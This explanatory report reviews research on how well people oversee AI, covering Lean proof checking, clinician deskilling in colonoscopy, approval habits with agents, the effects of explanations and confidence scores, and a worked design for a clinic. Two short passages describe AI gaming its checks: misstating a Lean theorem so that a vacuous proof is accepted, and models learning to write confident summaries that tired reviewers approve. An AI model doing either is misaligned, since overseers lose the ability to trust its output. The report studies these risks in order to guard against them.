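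Someone reading a research paper may be unable to tell why a method scored well. Suppose an agent reports that its new method answers 94% of test questions correctly. The method may work, the test questions may have been in its training data, or the scoring program may count blank answers as correct. The paper's table would look the same in all three cases, so rereading it or running the same code again wouldn't help. A checker needs a test whose result depends on which explanation is right. New questions would show whether the method had memorised the old ones, and scoring a sheet of blank answers would show whether the program counts them as correct.

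People don't always choose tests that would reveal an AI's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong with no obvious failure. Participants who missed these silent defects were often very confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't reveal the defect, while others saw evidence of it and misread it. This problem goes beyond automation bias, since a person can check the work and still choose a check that would pass whether or not the work is correct.

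AI checkers also have trouble noticing errors that look plausible. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested whether AI agents noticed when a software tool failed. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. A second AI may therefore be good at catching crashes but still miss a wrong number.

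### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has a much stronger check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The result doesn't depend on how plausible the proof looks or who wrote it. Ding and colleagues contrast this with systems in which a language model judges its own work.

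OpenAI's recent output shows how useful such a check could be. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

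People have to check the proofs in the remaining 400 or so manuscripts by reading them or translating them into a formal language. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because mathematicians can't read nearly that many papers in one day. A proof assistant would reject any step that a wrong sign made invalid, provided the code covered that step.

A program that checks formal proofs would accept a wrong sign in the theorem itself if the altered theorem were true and the proof were valid. It checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people have to check that the statement means what they intended.

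For example, suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal statement would be:

*For every number N, there is a number p such that p is greater than N, and p and p + 2 are both prime.*

An AI might write this instead:

*For every number N, there is a number p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.*

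The second statement is trivial if the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, because p can be 0. Zero is never greater than N, so the condition after "if" is never met, and in logic that makes the "if" statement true. Lean would accept a very short proof of this, although the proof establishes nothing about primes.

Definitions can cause similar trouble. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. Lean's standard library also defines division by zero as zero. These conventions are harmless to someone who knows them, but a formula that looks like ordinary arithmetic may mean something different in Lean.

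A mathematician can check for such mistakes without reading the whole proof. The formal statement may be only a few lines long even when the proof runs to thousands, though the mathematician also has to read any new definitions it uses. Trying the statement on simple cases helps, as does checking that its assumptions can all be true at once, since contradictory assumptions would allow a proof of anything. The mathematician should also confirm that the code adds no unproved assumptions and that the theorem in the manuscript is no broader than the one in the code.

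For a well-known problem, experts can write the formal statement before the AI starts and forbid the AI to change it. The AI then can't make the problem easier by misstating it, and other mathematicians can inspect the statement once and reuse it for every attempted proof. When an AI proposes a new theorem, nobody has written a statement in advance, so a mathematician has to compare the formal code with the claim in the manuscript and judge whether the result is new and worth knowing.

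## Do human skill and attention last over months of use?

A person who catches most of an AI's mistakes in a one-hour trial may catch a smaller share after six months. Researchers often plant errors in a third or half of a trial's cases, so participants see one every few minutes. A doctor who reviews 20 cases a day from an AI that is right 99% of the time sees one about once a week, and it is hard to keep looking for something so rare. Approving the AI's answers also becomes a habit, because doing so is almost always harmless. And a doctor who stops diagnosing without the AI gets less practice at it.

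According to Mitchell and colleagues, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. The system takes over the ordinary cases the operator used to practise on and leaves the rare and difficult ones to the operator. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) gives an example that predates modern AI. A group of accountants lost an automated accounting system they had used for more than a decade, and they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

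### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen during the examination.

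Four Polish centres introduced such an AI in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

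| Period | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it.

However, the study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have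 lowered detection, but they also included more men, which should have raised it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was 60 or older, but this adjustment could miss age differences within the two age groups.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. The examinations with AI don't establish the cause either. Detection would have fallen with or without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas, but it could also have fallen with AI if the doctors had become less attentive, because the AI might have made up for only part of the loss.

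The result also depends heavily on five of the 19 doctors. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen by about 2 percentage points instead of 6. The average number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

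### Two studies that found no loss

Sánchez's October 2026 review found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial published that June, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), looked for the same effect and did not find it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

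| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection changed significantly from before the AI was introduced to after it was removed, although both 95% intervals include a fall of about 5 points. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group was also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

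Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A doctor used to the AI's marks might look less carefully on a day without them, then recover after a few weeks, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, described by Pedersen and colleagues, is weak evidence against this explanation. Its doctors also did some examinations with AI and some without, and their unaided detection did not decline. But they may have improved for other reasons over three years, which could have hidden a decline. Nobody has yet replicated the Polish result, but hospitals should check whether their own doctors show a similar decline.

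Attention can also fade within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (2026), a conference abstract on 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, reports that doctors using AI had a detection rate of 49.9% in their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The AI's benefit disappeared after the first three procedures, possibly because the doctors grew tired of its alerts. A trial in which each doctor did only two or three procedures would have missed this decline.

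People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Scientific American describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which 52 software engineers did a basic programming task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is what a person reviewing an AI's code has to do. In colonoscopy, however, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations. That study had only six doctors. The results may also differ because the AI in colonoscopy shows trainees where to look, while a programming assistant can write the code for them.

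### What experienced users of AI agents do

Programmers have used AI agents long enough for their habits to change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, a programming agent that originally asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

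Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong, which would be a sensible use of attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less favourable. One of its headings is that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and these users still let 91% of turns run to the end.

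In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent, while 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an interruption isn't always a correction. Users who approve every step can stop a bad action by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. People who found Claude unreliable may have given up before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed.

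We can't tell from the number of approvals which interpretation is right. Suppose two programmers each used to approve 200 actions a day and now approve 10. One has told the agent to ask only before deleting data or sending anything outside the company, and reads each request carefully. The other got tired of the requests, switched most of them off and approves the rest without reading them. We could distinguish the two programmers only by counting the harmful actions each one stopped. Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

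A later test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), did count harmful actions. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

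The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and could partly reflect who got through the most requests. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome because it was replacing manual approval with the automated check. Still, a refusal rate of 5% for obviously dangerous commands is very low, and it fell to that level within one session rather than over months.

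Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Plans are rare and involve a real choice, so users apparently keep exercising judgment on decisions that need it.

### Too much to read

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that agents make this worse by producing more than anyone can review. A person overseeing an agent has to follow its plan, reasoning, tool use and changes, often while doing their own work. If an agent takes 400 actions in an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking that hour's work takes more than three hours. The person then has to skim, and gradually loses track of what the agent is doing. Developers may also treat approvals as evidence of good work when they train the next model,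 which would teach it to write confident summaries that tired reviewers easily approve.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act. They add that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. They argue largely from older research on automation and programmers' own accounts, and don't measure how much any reviewer's skill or attention declined. Still, the arithmetic about volume is hard to dispute, and it applies even to a reviewer whose skill and attention are intact.

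For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times in about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, and accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was right was 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. Participants were more confident that an answer was correct than that they could prove it.

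Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the hard part of solving problems with AI has moved from finding answers to checking them. This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence of a decline. People make more mistakes on harder problems with or without AI, and the study had no comparison group working without it. Different people took part in different waves, and only those who had used ChatGPT reported how confident they were in the answer, so the 35-point gap may partly reflect differences between the people being compared.

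### When a lost skill stops mattering

Some skills are not worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, tools have improved so much that surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

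Whether he would be right about AI depends on how many adenomas the AI misses. If an AI finds a share a of all adenomas, and the doctor finds a share h of those it misses, together they find a + (1 − a)h. If h falls by some amount, the total falls by (1 − a) times that amount. With an AI that finds 80% of adenomas, a drop in h from 75% to 60% lowers the total by 3 percentage points. With one that finds 98%, the same drop lowers the total by 0.3 points, which a hospital might accept in exchange for other benefits.

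But this assumes that the AI is always on. If it fails and the doctor's skill has declined equally for all adenomas, the loss is the full 15 points. The skill therefore stops mattering only if the AI is nearly always available (or the work can wait until it is) and something other than the doctor catches its serious mistakes. A hospital that makes the doctor responsible for catching the AI's errors can't also treat the doctor's skill as obsolete. Chehade's surgeons also had the advantage of practising the new way of operating every day. A doctor who goes from making diagnoses to approving them may not be practising anything that would help when the AI is wrong.

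### How a hospital could measure decline

A hospital can measure skill by having staff do some of their work without AI and comparing the results with their performance before the AI was introduced. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend such unaided work as practice. To avoid the problems of the Polish study, the hospital could introduce the AI in some departments months before others, in random order. If unaided detection fell only in the departments that had the AI, a change in season or national policy would be an unlikely cause.

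To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, the hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each before they started using AI, so the method can detect a decline across a group much sooner than in one doctor.

To measure attention, the hospital occasionally inserts a known error into the AI's output, records whether the reviewer catches it, and removes it before it can affect a patient. If one reviewer catches 20 of 25 planted errors in the first half of the year and 15 of 25 in the second, the drop could easily be luck, but the same drop across ten reviewers, from 200 of 250 to 150 of 250, is almost certainly not.

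The two measures are most useful together. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors but still do well unaided, they have probably stopped looking closely, and shorter sessions or a change of task may help. If their unaided work has also got worse, they need practice. Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which helps reviewers stay watchful but means the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who fear that may learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

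## Which interface features make human judgment count?

A hospital whose reviewers miss errors can give them more practice or change the interface, for example by adding forced pauses or traffic-light warnings. A more common change is to explain the AI's answer, in the hope that reviewers who see the reasoning will notice when the answer is wrong. Researchers have seldom checked whether reviewers do. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review of 37 studies that added explanations to AI readings of skin-cancer images, of which only three measured the effect on people.

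### Explanations that persuade

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested four displays on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The figures here come from their preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI.

Members of the public looked at 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, with and without an AI's help. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. One group saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The other groups also got a heat map of the important parts of the photograph, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

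| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the highest average accuracy, but it also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so both effects reflect people agreeing with the AI more often. Agreement rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and by 21.1 points when it was wrong, so people became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Average accuracy was still high because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

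This is partly because GPT-4V wrote reasons for diagnoses that a separate image classifier had already made. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. An explanation written to fit a given answer can sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can make readers more confident without helping them spot errors. When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence matched their accuracy less well with the written explanations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

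The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. Wrong AI answers barely affected their accuracy. In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author says clinicians catch bad explanations by checking them against their own training.

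That may be true, but people who get one case in nine right can't become much less accurate. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, so the physicians must have put its correct answer first less than half the time. Some of their apparent resistance may have been reluctance to follow the AI at all. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise matters, since the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

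Physicians gained most from the plain answer (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The written explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

Radiologists in another experiment were most accurate when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning for its diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).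 The single diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list, not with the single diagnosis. When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the list's first choice 80% of the time, the single diagnosis 31% of the time and the step-by-step answer 30% of the time. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the list's first choice. On cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although it did have one in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI was correct.

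The evidence on dermatologists is also mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations made 116 clinicians more confident and more trusting but no more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations raised the average diagnostic accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of the 76 did worse. Hospitals therefore can't assume that explanations will help their staff catch errors, even if the explanations make staff more confident.

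### When a confidence number helps

Reviewers can use an AI's stated confidence to decide where to spend their time, provided the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Models differ greatly in this, even when they are equally accurate. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI systems answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence. On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5% correctly.

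| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the half it was more confident about | 79% | 84% |
| Accuracy on the other half | 66% | 61% |

Suppose cases are split in half by how confident the model is, and a reviewer would get 75% right in each half. Handing the less confident half to the reviewer would raise accuracy there by 14 points with Claude and by 9 with GPT-5.4. In the more confident half, the reviewer would do worse than either model. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a hospital has to test accuracy and this separation individually.

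Some models' stated confidence carries very little information. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values for all its answers, and the Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases.

A confidence number also has to change what the reviewer does. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, it added almost nothing when people received only the statements the AI was unsure about. A number is also a weak safeguard by itself. The members of the public who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. There was no comparison group that saw no number, so it is unknown whether the number reduced the loss.

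### Editing plans and approving steps

People reviewing an AI agent can step in before it has an answer to explain. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent, built on the older model GPT-3.5, that wrote a plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The six tasks included paying a credit card bill, setting alarms and booking a trip. Some participants could edit the plan, some had to approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither.

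| What the person controlled | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Each step | 53% |
| The plan | 47% |
| The plan and each step | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant, but the effects on some individual tasks were larger. For a currency exchange, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent always missed one of them. Editing the plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. For the alarms, the plan was already correct, and editing it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%.

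Having people approve each step helped most with the trip task. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 6% when nobody intervened and 23% when people approved each step. People could easily recognise the mistake when approving the step because they could compare the itinerary directly with the request.

People were poor at judging the plans. Three of the six plans were flawed, and among participants who could not edit them, between 79% and 97% trusted each one. Participants who could edit the plans were no better at knowing which to trust, and they found the work more demanding. He and colleagues suspect the plans were plausible enough to mislead people.

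Microsoft's research system Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, combines several such controls. Users can edit its plan and take over the browser, and they must approve any action that can't be undone. *Magentic-UI (2025)* describes an evaluation on 162 tasks in which the user was replaced by an AI model that was either more capable than the agent or had extra information. This can test whether good help improves the agent's work, but not whether real people notice when help is needed.

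Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied that question with three groups of 12 people. The first group used Magentic-UI without modifications. They nearly always ordered the right pizza, but 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from an aquarium pass produced a wrong answer. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart on the screen contained two.

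The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart of the process was the least useful for finding errors. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable, and a flowchart shows the approach but not how well the agent carried out each step. A summary that listed the task's requirements did best, so the last version of the interface listed both the requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result resembles the one for written explanations of skin diagnoses.

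Live supervision also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites designed to manipulate visitors, with its plan on one side of the screen and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed what the agent did. Many protected themselves by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected.

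Checkpoints can save time even if they don't catch more errors. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 20. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 17 steps, but if the user checks after step 5, it has to redo two. Each check also takes time, so Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that spaces the checks to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, their checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Participants had to find and repair the agent's mistakes either way, so the study doesn't show that checkpoints make an inattentive user more careful.

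### Measuring the reviewer as well as the AI

An organisation can't find out how well its reviewers work by asking them. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)* reports that 30.8% of surveyed software practitioners review an agent's changes step by step, and its interviewees tended to become less involved as they grew more confident in the agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a preliminary study of 12 people found that users could later describe having paid less attention but might not notice it at the time.

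Chatrath and colleagues, at the company Scale AI, propose testing the AI and its reviewers as one system, which they call Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, or READY. For an AI that settles confident cases and sends the rest to people, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the AI settles, a is its accuracy on those cases, and h is how often human review of the other cases ends in a correct result. The cost per case is the cost of running the AI plus (1 − c) times the cost of a review. An organisation chooses a target for reliability and then goes through four steps:

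1. Run the AI on cases with known answers and record its answers and confidence.
2. Use half the cases to find the confidence threshold that needs the least human review and still beats the target by a safety margin.
3. Fix that threshold and apply it to the other half.
4. Accept the arrangement only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability reaches the target.

One model, GLM-5.2, sent only 10.9% of cases to people and reached 76.2%, just over the 76% target. It still failed the test because its lower limit was 72.5%.

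At the same target, Claude Sonnet 5 needed human review of 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, although the two were almost equally accurate. A hospital that compared only their accuracy would not have seen that GPT-5.4 would give its staff about a third more cases to review. Chatrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into results at one target, because the threshold can't be set exactly for a model that uses few distinct confidence values, and people may then have to review more cases than necessary.

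Nobody reviewed the escalated cases in this test. The calculation assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time, which the experiments on wrong advice suggest could be optimistic, especially as escalated cases tend to be harder. The researchers also calculated the lowest review success rate (h) at which each arrangement would still pass. It was 68% for Claude and 81% for GPT-5.4, so at 70% only the arrangement with Claude would pass.

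READY allows an organisation to measure h instead of assuming it, and a hospital should do so. It could give its usual staff escalated cases with known answers, on the usual screen and under the usual time pressure, and count how many end correctly. If the screen shows the AI's answer, the hospital should report the results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

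### A worked design: drafting replies to patients

Suppose a clinic wants an AI to draft replies to 1,000 patient messages a week. The numbers in this example are invented. Messages that mention a warning sign, such as chest pain, go straight to a nurse without a draft and are not counted in the 1,000.

For a few weeks, the clinic's nurses review every draft, while a second group of clinicians with the full records decides which drafts and final replies are sound. The clinic tries two ways of reviewing messages about symptoms. In one, the nurse sees the draft immediately. In the other, the nurse first sees only the message and the patient's record, decides how urgent the problem is, and notes any question the patient still needs to answer.

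| Type of message | Drafts a week | Faulty drafts | Faults the nurse fixes | Sound drafts the nurse spoils | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments and forms | 400 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Medicines and test results | 350 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Symptoms, draft shown first | 250 | 30 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Symptoms, nurse's view first | 250 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 4 |

Reviewing the appointment messages takes almost seven hours a week and leaves two more faulty replies than sending the drafts unread. Reviewing the other two types removes more faults than it adds. The clinic therefore plans to send appointment replies automatically and spend the time saved on symptom messages, with the nurse giving a view first.

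| | Faulty replies a week | Drafts reviewed | Nurses' time a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 48 | 0% | 0 hours |
| Review everything, draft first | 35 | 100% | 27 hours |
| Chosen design | 29 | 60% | 28 hours |

The chosen design takes slightly more time than reviewing everything, but that time goes where the faults are. The clinic sorts messages by their content rather than relying on the AI's confidence alone, and a nurse receives any message that mentions a symptom, medicine or test result. For example, if a patient writes "Can I move Tuesday's appointment, my leg has swollen up", the AI might draft a confident reply about Thursday and miss the swollen leg.

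The nurse needs different screens for different messages. For a question about medicines, the draft can come first, with each dose and date next to the line in the record it came from. The nurse can then check the facts without redoing the work, as doctors did when they corrected invented facts in g-AMIE's notes. For symptoms, the record may not contain a fact the nurse needs, and a fluent draft could stop the nurse from looking for it. The screen leaves out the AI's argument for its reply but lists what the draft assumes, such as "the pain is not getting worse". Given the results with Magentic-UI, the clinic shouldn't count on the nurse catching errors from that list. Rejecting a draft should take no more clicks than accepting it.

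The benefit of having the nurse go first is the most doubtful part of this design. In the skin experiments, whether people gave a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's made no difference to their final accuracy, and going first didn't help with the heart sounds either, though Zewe reports that it might be more effective. The clinic can test this by randomly assigning symptom messages to the two screens and planting known faults in some drafts. It would need about 100 planted faults for each screen to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of faults fixed. If the difference doesn't appear, the clinic should go back to showing the draft first, which would save more than eight hours a week.

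Automatic sending needs a stricter test. Suppose the clinic counts a reply as harmful if it delays care or gives wrong medical information, and will accept at most one harmful appointment reply in 1,000. By the same calculation as for Utah's prescription renewals, it would need about 3,000 appointment drafts in a row without a harmful one, which takes seven or eight weeks at 400 a week. If the people checking those drafts notice only half the harmful ones, it would need twice as many drafts. Until then, nurses keep approving the drafts.

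Once replies go out unread, a random sample of 40 a week would include a faulty one in fewer than half of weeks. The clinic would learn more from patients who write again, phone or come in within a few days of an automatic reply. If a reply is harmful, the clinic should go back to reviewing replies to that type of message until it knows the cause. Any new version of the AI should have to pass the test again.

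By the same figures, a more accurate AI could justify more autonomy for messages about medicines. Nurses spend nearly 12 hours a week reviewing these messages, which leaves seven fewer faulty replies, or about 100 minutes for each faulty reply avoided. If the AI made only four faulty drafts in 350, and nurses still fixed faulty drafts and spoiled good ones at the same rates, review would no longer reduce the number of faults. The risk of a wrong dose of a blood thinner could still be a good reason to keep a nurse on those messages.
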